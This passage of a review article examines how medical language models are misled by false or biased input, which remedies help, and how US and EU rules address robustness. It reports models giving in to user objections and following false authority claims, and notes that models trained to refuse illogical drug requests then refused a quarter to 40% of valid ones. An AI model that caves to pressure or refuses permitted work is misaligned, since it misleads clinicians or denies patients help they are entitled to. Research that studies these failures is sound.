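Ping and colleagues examined the longer reasoning that several open models write before answering. After a user objected, models that gave in were more likely to have questioned their earlier answer in this reasoning. But other parts of the model may have already produced the change of answer, with the reasoning only accompanying it. Researchers could test this by editing the reasoning, for instance deleting the self-questioning, and seeing whether the answer changes.

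### Warnings in the prompt

A warning is the easiest remedy to apply, because it adds only a few sentences to the input. Zhou and colleagues tested one on three models, using 600 questions from MedMisBench, each with one false sentence. They warned the models that the added medical context might be false, outdated, irrelevant or misleading, and told them to ignore it if it conflicted with the case or with accepted knowledge.

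| Model | Flip rate, no warning | Flip rate, warning | Clean accuracy, no warning | Clean accuracy, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.3% | 48.3% | 85.3% | 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.0% | 28.5% | 77.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.5% | 57.4% | 47.7% | 49.7% |

The warning described the test almost exactly, yet the models changed between 28% and 57% of their right answers. Part of the improvement may be noise. In another run on the same questions without the warning, Claude's flip rate was 35.0%, which would make its improvement 6.5 points instead of 10.5. Gemini's loss of accuracy on clean questions looks more reliable, since it scored at least 84.2% in all three runs without the warning.

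Zuo and colleagues tried three instructions on conversations with patients who were committed to a wrong diagnosis. Telling the model to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points in all six models. Telling it to watch for the patient's bias changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +7.8 points, and telling it to separate facts from opinions changed accuracy by between −7.0 and +2.5. Lowering the temperature did not help, and it reduced the smallest Gemini model's accuracy by 13.3 points. Huang and colleagues' warnings also had mixed effects, greatly reducing the models' tendency to choose the first option but making answers to judgement problems 4.4% less accurate.

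Nadkarni and Omar tested two opposing instructions. One told the model to prioritise base rates and to treat vivid details, such as travel or family history, as decisive only if they materially changed the probability. The other told it to avoid missing rare or serious diseases and to give such details substantial weight. The table shows results for the core panel of 20 models on all 100 case families.

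| Instruction | Correct, clean | Correct, with cue | Chose lure, clean | Chose lure, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 61.2% | 35.4% | 23.1% | 57.9% |
| Prioritise base rates | 69.6% | 57.1% | 16.7% | 35.1% |
| Watch for rare disease | 35.1% | 18.9% | 48.1% | 75.1% |

The base-rate instruction reduced the cue-induced increase in lure choices from 34.8 points to 18.4. Under this instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 was as accurate with the cue (75.0%) as without it (74.8%). The rare-disease instruction doubled the share of lures chosen even in the clean cases, so it mostly made the models favour rarer diagnoses in general. A hospital that instructs a model never to miss a dangerous disease may unintentionally cause the same effect.

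### More reasoning

Extra reasoning effort costs time and money, and its effect differs between models. Zhou and colleagues ran four models at two settings each.

| Model and settings | Clean accuracy | Flip rate, one false sentence | Accuracy, one false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, none → medium | 74.9% → 81.3% | 39.6% → 36.1% | 47.8% → 53.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low → medium | 70.3% → 75.6% | 42.6% → 39.9% | 43.2% → 47.5% |
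| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low → high | 83.1% → 83.5% | 61.7% → 65.0% | 32.6% → 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, minimal → medium | 71.0% → 77.6% | 37.5% → 54.0% | 47.4% → 37.2% |

More reasoning made Flash-Lite better at clean questions but much worse at questions containing a false sentence. Its flip rate rose from 55.2% to 78.8% for claims from an authority and from 41.7% to 67.7% for claims with no source, but stayed at about 14% for claims from patients. This pattern may arise because a model that accepts a false rule as a premise applies it more consistently when it has more steps to work with. The extra steps would help only if the model used some of them to check the rule. This explanation is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it.

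Even GPT-5.4 did not improve on every type of claim. Its flip rate fell for claims from authorities and patients but rose slightly, from 53.4% to 55.1%, for claims with no source.

### Search and verified answers

A model that can look things up can check a suspicious claim. Zhou and colleagues gave two Gemini models a tool for searching and reading web pages and had them verify their sources before answering. The flip rate fell from 81.5% to 16.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 78.3% to 40.7% for Flash-Lite.

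These are the largest improvements of any remedy in MedMisBench, but they are based on the 93 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 27 of the clean versions correctly without search and 31 with it. Its flips fell from 22 of those 27 answers to 5 of the 31. The small rise in clean accuracy suggests that search mainly helped the model reject the false claims, rather than find the answers online. Search also adds several steps to each answer.

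Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the model's instructions, as a perfect retrieval system might. Models then accepted a false claim in the first message 1.3% of the time, compared with 3.7% without the verified answer. When the user objected to a correct first answer, models with the verified answer still gave in 6.3% of the time, compared with 7.8% without it. This second test included only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so its two rates understate the benefit if the verified answer also helped models get more of the hard questions right at first. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, Ping and colleagues found that the odds of giving in to an objection were 2.3 times as high without the verified answer.

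### Expressing doubt and combining runs

Lopez and colleagues changed how they presented the clinician's input to GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one version, the instructions described the user as inexperienced. In another, the clinician began the message by stating that they were not confident in their reasoning. A third version used both.

The misleading list had cut the share of GPT-5's answers that included the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and all three versions reversed that drop. The changes also made the models less likely to repeat unwise next steps. Averaged over the three models, the share of moderately harmful steps that a model repeated in most runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%, but the share of potentially fatal steps repeated that often fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%. The changes reduced repetition least in GPT-5, and one of the three versions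 increased the share of potentially fatal steps that GPT-5 repeated at least once.

Adding a sentence that expresses doubt takes almost no effort, but clinicians who are confidently wrong will not add it themselves. A hospital could add it to every message automatically, though this would describe some doctors as unsure when they are not.

Majority filtering runs the same case 20 times and keeps only the next steps that appear in more than half of the runs. It doesn't depend on the clinician being honest. Lopez and colleagues report that it cut the share of repeated steps by 58% for moderate harm and 84% for potentially fatal harm, compared with counting every step that appeared at least once. A doctor normally sees a single run, though, so the benefit in practice would be smaller. The filter can also make a consistent error more likely to reach the doctor. If each run has a 60% chance of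 containing a bad step, that step would pass the filter about 76% of the time. Filtering also requires 20 times as much computing as a single run.

### A second model for the diagnosis

Zuo and colleagues had one model talk to the patient, then gave the transcript to o1-mini, a reasoning model, to choose the diagnosis. The table compares how much accuracy fell when the patient was committed to a wrong answer.

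| Model in the conversation | Loss, same model diagnoses (points) | Loss, o1-mini diagnoses (points) | Accuracy with committed patient, same model → o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 | 5.5 | 65.8% → 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 12.4 | 73.8% → 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.5 | 11.2 | 48.5% → 67.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0 | 10.6 | 47.5% → 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 25.8 | 12.5 | 35.5% → 65.8% |
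| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.0 | 14.8 | 25.0% → 63.7% |

Zuo and colleagues state that the second model, o1-mini, recovered between 90% and 139% of the lost accuracy for every model except GPT-4o. Those percentages mix two effects, because o1-mini was also better at diagnosing patients with no fixed belief. The middle columns separate the two effects and show that the patient's belief still lowered accuracy considerably.

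When o1-mini held the conversation itself, its accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%. The transcripts from the other models probably reflected some of the patient's slant or lacked answers to questions o1-mini would have asked. Using the stronger model throughout would have been safer in this test, though Zuo and colleagues consider it slower, more expensive and less suited to talking with patients.

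### Training a model to refuse

Chen and colleagues first tried to fix the drug-name problem with prompts. When they told the models they could refuse and should first recall what they knew about the drugs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. Llama 3 8B also began refusing, but usually without giving the right reason. Chen and colleagues point out that such hints do not scale, because someone has to know in advance which fact the model should recall.

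The researchers then trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 illogical drug requests, each paired with a clear refusal. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training set, GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama's from 30% to 99%. GPT-4o mini gave the right reason for refusing 79% of the time, and Llama 70%. Gains were similar for requests about singers, writers and place names, so the models had learned something broader than a list of drugs. The models' scores on ten general and medical benchmarks barely changed. To use this method, a hospital would need to be able to train its model, and would have to repeat the work when it changed models.

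### Which remedies still let true information through?

A remedy also needs testing on true information that should change the answer, and some of these studies included such a test.

| Remedy | True information in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about false context | one true sentence among false ones | accuracy rose by 3.5 to 6.0 points |
| Base-rate instruction | none | unknown |
| More reasoning (GPT-5) | a clinician arguing for the right diagnosis | accepted about 27% of corrections, down from 86% |
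| Search (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | one true sentence among false ones | accuracy rose from 44.1% to 52.7% |
| Signals of uncertainty | an expert's list with the right diagnosis | kept the benefit of the list |
| Majority filter | an expert's helpful next steps | kept 73.1% and removed 20.5% |
| Second model | neutral patients, but none with a correct self-diagnosis | unknown for correct beliefs |
| Training to refuse | 20 valid requests | GPT-4o mini complied with 15, Llama 3 8B with 12 |

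Of these approaches, the signals of uncertainty worked best, because they reduced the harm from bad input and kept the diagnostic benefit of good input. The tests that mixed true and false sentences are less demanding, because the true sentence always supported the right option and a model could often recognise it from its own knowledge. A harder test would supply only a true and surprising fact, such as a recent change to a guideline.

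After Chen and colleagues' training, GPT-4o mini refused a quarter of the valid requests and Llama refused 40%, though the researchers conclude that the training did not cause excessive refusals. The test included only 20 valid requests, so GPT-4o mini's true refusal rate could be between about 11% and 47%. If one request in a hundred rested on a confusion between drug names, a model that refused a quarter of valid requests would refuse about 25 of them for each confused request it caught. The models did explain their refusals, so a user could rephrase and try again.

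The base-rate instruction raises the most serious concern because a model could have scored well by ignoring travel. Nadkarni and Omar had revised or removed every case in which the cue made the lure the right answer. Suppose 1,000 patients fit the description of the young man who returned from Nigeria with a fever, and 90 of them have malaria, the 9% rate from the earlier invented example. Their descriptions are identical, so a model would name malaria equally often in patients with and without it. At the core panel's average rates, it would name malaria for 57.9% of patients under the neutral instruction and 35.1% under the base-rate instruction.

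| Instruction | Malaria cases missed (of 90) | False alarms (of 910) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 38 | 527 |
| Prioritise base rates | 58 | 319 |

The instruction would prevent about ten false alarms for each extra missed case. That could be a good trade-off for a mild disease, but not for malaria, where a missed case can be fatal and a false alarm leads only to a blood test.

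## Do test results carry over to real clinics and real users?

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies that tested the robustness of medical LLMs, using a search that covered January 2023 to September 2025. They judged that only 11 studies (33%) mimicked a plausible clinical situation. Three mixed plausible and implausible tests, and the other 19 were implausible for one of three reasons. Misleading prompts, which add confusing, incomplete or contradictory information, appeared in 49% of the studies. Adversarial prompts, which deliberately exploit a model's weaknesses, appeared in 39%.

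| Reason | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional misrepresentation (deception that would not arise in a real exchange) | 15 | asking the model to explain why a wrong answer is right |
| Workflow violation (input in a form that no clinic produces) | 3 | replacing medical terms with a placeholder |
| Attribute mutation (changing a basic fact about the patient) | 1 | swapping the patient's gender |

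Chang and colleagues say they judged whether a clinician could plausibly ask the question, not whether the information in it was correct, because real records contain errors. Some of their decisions seem inconsistent with that rule. For example, they classed Omar and colleagues' vignettes with invented medical details as intentional misrepresentation. But a model receives only the text, which is the same whether a researcher planted a wrong test name or a doctor mistyped it. Those vignettes may still be unrealistic, because invented diseases are much rarer in real notes than wrong dates or doses.

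The review also classed BiasMedQA and a study of small talk during consultations as intentional misrepresentation, although colleagues offer opinions and patients chat in real clinics. Yet it accepted as plausible an experiment modelled on Solomon Asch's conformity studies, in which a group agrees on a wrong answer. It classed the gender swap in *The MedPerturb Dataset* as implausible too, although each version describes an ordinary patient and the swap is apparent only when the versions are compared. Moving these four studies into the plausible group would raise its share from 33% to 45%.

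A plausible error may still be rare. Suppose 2% of referral letters contain a false statement that matters, a model follows half of those statements, and the clinician misses half of the resulting errors. Then 0.5% of patients receive wrong care because of the model. A robustness test estimates only how often the model follows false statements, and that estimate may not hold for the product that people use.

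### How the test itself affects the result

The answer format can affect whether a model looks safe. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same description of an asthma attack 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to reply with one of four letters and all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it all 25 times in both formats.

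A model that memorized a public test question during training may answer it correctly no matter what sentence researchers add to it, so the model looks more robust than it would be with a new patient.

Most researchers also send their questions through a developer interface, which gives access to the model alone. A finished product may add its own instructions, web search, memory of earlier conversations and safety messages, any of which could change the result.

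People have often moved on to newer models by the time a study is published. Large trials with human participants are especially slow. For example, the trial of chatbots with members of the public discussed below collected its data between August and October 2024 and was published in February 2026.

### ChatGPT Health

More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to an OpenAI report covered in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, including Omar, Klang and Nadkarni, began testing it through its website. They report the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

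They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without objective findings such as blood tests, and made 16 versions of each of the resulting 60 vignettes. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had offered a misleading opinion about the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Half of the vignettes had a single correct level:

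| Correct advice | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

The emergency result attracted the most attention, because 33 of the 64 responses (52%) told the patient to wait for an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. But the 52% is a poor estimate of how ChatGPT Health handles emergencies in general. The 64 responses came from only four vignettes about two conditions, asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health never recommended too little care.

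The misleading opinions had a modest effect. In some versions, the patient reported false reassurance, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, and in others a false alarm. Among the 30 vignettes with two acceptable levels of urgency, these statements raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240), but 30 of the 32 stayed within the acceptable range. The statements had no significant effect where only one level was correct.

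In their abstract, Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the changes to relatives and friends who played down symptoms, and state that most changes were towards less urgent care. Only 21 of the 40 changes were in that direction, and eight of the 40 occurred without any such statement from a relative or friend. The small effect fits the MedMisBench results, in which claims from patients and families misled models far less often than claims from authorities.

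More worryingly, normal test results stopped ChatGPT Health from displaying a banner with a crisis line in one vignette, about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette contained only the history, and in none of the 16 when it also contained normal blood results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide. Only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts ever triggered the banner. The banner is part of the product, so a test through the developer interface could have missed this failure.

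### Replies to the ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The prompt did restrict the conversation by requiring the model to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google one version of each of the 60 vignettes in four formats. "Too little care" in the table refers to the same four emergency vignettes.

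| Wording and answer format | Answers that matched the key, all 60 vignettes | Too little care, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style wording, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Here free text made the models look worse, the opposite of its effect in the earlier asthma experiment. Much of the difference came from the scoring. Many free-text answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. The four-level scale has no category for same-day care, so two LLM graders usually placed this advice under "24–48 hours". Across all vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers to patient-style messages made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report.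 In a real conversation, the patient could reply and the model could revise its advice.

The answer key is also open to question. A clinician who reviewed a sample of the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed the emergency department. This is one person's opinion against that of the three physicians who set the key, who agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.90). But one of the three had also compiled the guidelines they relied on.

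Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health in Australia, so their reply does not show that it recommends enough care in emergencies. Their 16.7% also covers only one of the 16 versions of each vignette. On that version, ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in one of the four emergencies, so 16.7% should be compared with 25%, not 52%. Four answers are too few to tell whether the two rates really differ.

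CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that OpenAI has since announced Health in ChatGPT, a new space for medical records. Newer models may also do better at triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 test on respiratory questions, found that ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care in 4.7% of 150 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. On the 50 high-risk responses, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. The questions differed from those in the January test, so the lower rates do not show that the newer models would pass it.

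### Do physicians catch wrong advice?

A misled model does less harm if the physician rejects its answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough scrutiny. The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult advice from GPT-4o. Half received the model's original advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six vignettes.

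| Measure | Original advice | Advice with errors | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

About 70% of the participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The scores appear to cover all six vignettes, though the advice contained errors in only three. If those errors did not affect scores on the other three, the physicians scored about 28 points lower on reasoning and 37 points lower on diagnosis in the three with errors.

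The trial had no group working without advice, so it cannot show whether the faulty advice was worse than none. Other research suggests it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice lowered their accuracy below its unaided level.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were not from an LLM, and a 30% error rate after a perfect start is unusual.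 *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that an LLM's list of diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased lists removed much of the benefit.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports more favourable results from a trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical LLM from Google. The cardiologists made fewer errors overall with AMIE's help. They reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of its responses, and the paper concludes that they usually identified such errors. However, the 6.5% excludes any errors they missed, and many that they reported were mild and easy to check, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. A wrong diagnosis supported by a plausible argument would be harder to spot.

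A model's stated confidence is unlikely to help users spot its errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in each answer. Of 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies in which a chatbot recommended too little care.

Ratings from other models may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained inserted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. Three LLMs from different families supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). But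 the researchers had planted the errors in the advice, so the rating models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. If a misleading note had caused an error, it could have misled the rating models too.

### Members of the public

People without medical training are less likely to catch a mistake, and they decide what to tell the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant received up to two of ten newly written scenarios, decided what kind of care the patient needed and listed the conditions that might be responsible. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

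Bean and colleagues gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

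The transcripts show where the information was lost.

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model with the full scenario | 90.8–99.2% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7–73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | below 34.5% |

Participants left important details out of their first message in 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. One focused too much on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case, much as models followed the travel cue in Nadkarni and Omar's study. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

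The larger loss came afterwards, when participants left out relevant conditions the model had mentioned. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at identifying the correct ones.

All three models are now old, and stronger ones might ask better questions. But higher test scores would not guarantee an improvement, because the models' accuracy on matching MedQA questions was largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated ones, these named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their scores did not predict which scenarios real people found difficult. This is a reason for caution about all results from simulated patients.

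Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 pieces of chatbot advice, five of them inaccurate. Between 11% and 36% of participants judged each inaccurate piece to be accurate. When the inaccurate advice was about chest pain, only 42% disagreed that it was accurate. Whether the advice sounded confident or tentative made little difference, and disclaimers did not consistently make people more likely to seek a second opinion. The researchers, not clinicians, decided which advice was accurate, and participants only reported what they would do.

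### When the clinician and the model make the same mistake

A model and a clinician can usefully check each other if they tend to be wrong about different patients. Suppose each is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases.

| | Errors independent | Errors coincide completely |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 900 |
| Only the clinician wrong | 90 | 0 |
| Only the model wrong | 90 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 100 |

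Suppose a clinician and a model are each right in 90% of 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases (10% × 10%), and the other 90 of the clinician's 100 errors produce a disagreement that could lead someone to look again. If their errors coincide, both are wrong in 10% of cases and the model catches none of the clinician's errors, even though its accuracy is still 90%.

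*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, October 2026) proposes that each hospital measure this overlap before it adopts a model. Clinicians would record their diagnosis and plan before seeing the model's answer. The hospital would run a fixed version of the model on the same information, score both against an agreed standard, and count the four outcomes in the table. It would then repeat the test with clinicians using the model, because working together can change the errors each makes.

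In an example invented by Amoei and colleagues, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of cases, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The example's 1.5% is 2.1 times that rate. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors.

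That threshold would be very hard to apply. By the paper's own calculation, even a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts review that many cases every time the model changed. The simple overlap rate also counts cases where the clinician and the model choose different wrong diagnoses, even though that disagreement could prompt a second look.

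Nobody has published this breakdown for a hospital's own cases, as far as Amoei and colleagues know. They cite an encouraging comparison on 2,133 vignettes, in which models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from other models' errors. However, they also cite evidence that mammograms radiologists find difficult tend to be difficult for AI.

Misleading input can make a model a poor check on clinicians even if its errors are independent of theirs. In Nadkarni and Omar's matched cases, clinicians chose the lure 27.8% of the time when the cue was present, and the three strongest models chose it 59.4% of the time. If these choices were independent, then in 1,000 such cases a model with that rate would choose the lure in 165 of the 278 cases where the clinician did, and in 429 of the 722 where the clinician did not.

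The order in which the clinician and the model answer also matters. In a randomised trial cited by Amoei and colleagues, an analysis of 58 sampled cases found that the model included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. Lopez and colleagues described the same echoing.

### Evidence on patient outcomes

Some large studies involve real users, but they measure outcomes that are only indirectly related to health. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults one of three chatbots in the Google Health App. Two were designed to help people prepare for a medical appointment, and their users more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask than users of the third. Clinicians gave all three similarly high safety ratings. Participants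 completed a survey immediately after the conversation, so their answers could not show whether their care improved.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment involving 179 physicians and about 17,700 completed visits in June and early July 2025. The researchers randomised physicians, then the participating physicians' patients, to visits with or without access to a medical chatbot. They tracked patients' use of outpatient care from October to December. This design can detect effects that a vignette cannot, including changes in how physicians treat patients who have no chatbot. But outpatient use is an ambiguous measure of health, since a patient may return because a treatment failed or because the physician arranged a sensible follow-up.

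Evidence of harm is mostly indirect. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study by Zada and colleagues in which evaluators reviewed 94 ChatGPT answers to incomplete self-diagnosis questions and judged only 31% correct. The study did not measure whether the wrong answers led to misdiagnosis or delayed treatment. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports a lawsuit in which a user alleges serious harm. Even if a court upholds the claim, a single case cannot show how often such harm occurs or how often a chatbot prompts someone to seek care in time.

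## What should be tested before and after a system enters use?

Published tests rarely use a hospital's own records or staff, or the finished product, so a hospital has to do some of the testing itself. Regulators in the United States and the European Union set minimum requirements, but these include little about misleading input.

### US rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exclusion. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and is not binding. Under FDA's reading of the law, software falls outside device regulation only if it meets all four of these conditions:

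- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments and monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

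Most tests of medical LLMs involve reading a typed case and listing possible diagnoses. Software that does this for a doctor could meet all four criteria, so it might reach doctors without FDA review. But the FDA expects the information behind a recommendation to come from well-understood and accepted sources, which may be hard to show for a model trained on general web text.

FDA also does not intend to enforce device rules on otherwise qualifying software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. As Nadkarni and Omar found, a misled model can misjudge how probable the alternatives are, with high confidence.

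Software for patients remains a device, though FDA does not enforce the rules for some low-risk products. Software for urgent decisions is also a device, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. For example, FDA would not enforce device rules on a program that estimates a patient's general risk of a heart attack or stroke from well-established measurements, but it would enforce them on a program that predicts a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours. An emergency triage assistant would therefore normally be a device.

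To meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends that software show the clinician any missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. This is the closest the guidance comes to addressing robustness, but it does not call for a test. The condition also depends on the displayed reasoning being what produced the answer, and models often leave the misleading detail out of their explanations. The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), criticises FDA for citing only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute to support its concern about automation bias. The recent trials with physicians would be better support.

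For products that do count as devices, FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI throughout a product's life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It was still a draft in May 2026, according to *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Ran Chen, 2026). FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, as Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports. The decision-support guidance issued three weeks later still lists the withdrawn document among FDA's existing policies.

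### EU rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that arise from interaction with people. A false referral letter or two conflicting medicine lists seem to fit this description. The article does not name a test or a pass mark, and it leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. Article 9 requires makers to test against measures and thresholds set in advance, but makers choose the measures.

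Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The maker must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse when the advice contained errors.

Neither article applies to medical systems yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both.

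| System | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Emergency patient triage (Annex III of the Act) | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need an outside assessment (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The rules apply to other systems already on the market only if their makers significantly change the design after the relevant date. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where makers can skip parts of Articles 9 to 15 because device law already gives equal protection.

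Under the draft examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, software that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk, but software that only transcribes emergency calls is not. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a triage tool that is also a medical device must satisfy both the AI Act and device law. Such a tool falls under both annexes, so the earlier date would presumably apply.

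Neither FDA's decision-support guidance nor Articles 14 and 15 explicitly require a test with misleading or incomplete input. A compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, *Article 15*, comes closer. It includes a yes-or-no item on whether the maker has completed and recorded robustness tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions". But a weak test could satisfy this item, and the checklist has no legal force.

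### Reporting guidelines

Reporting guidelines apply to published studies, not products. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 checklist for medical studies of LLMs, covers the model and version, the prompts and settings, the dates of the data and how researchers handled missing data. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for randomised trials, covers how researchers handled poor-quality or unavailable input and the results of any error analysis. These details help a hospital judge whether a result applies to the product it is considering. But the checklists only cover reporting, so a study can comply without testing misleading input.

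### A test plan for a triage assistant

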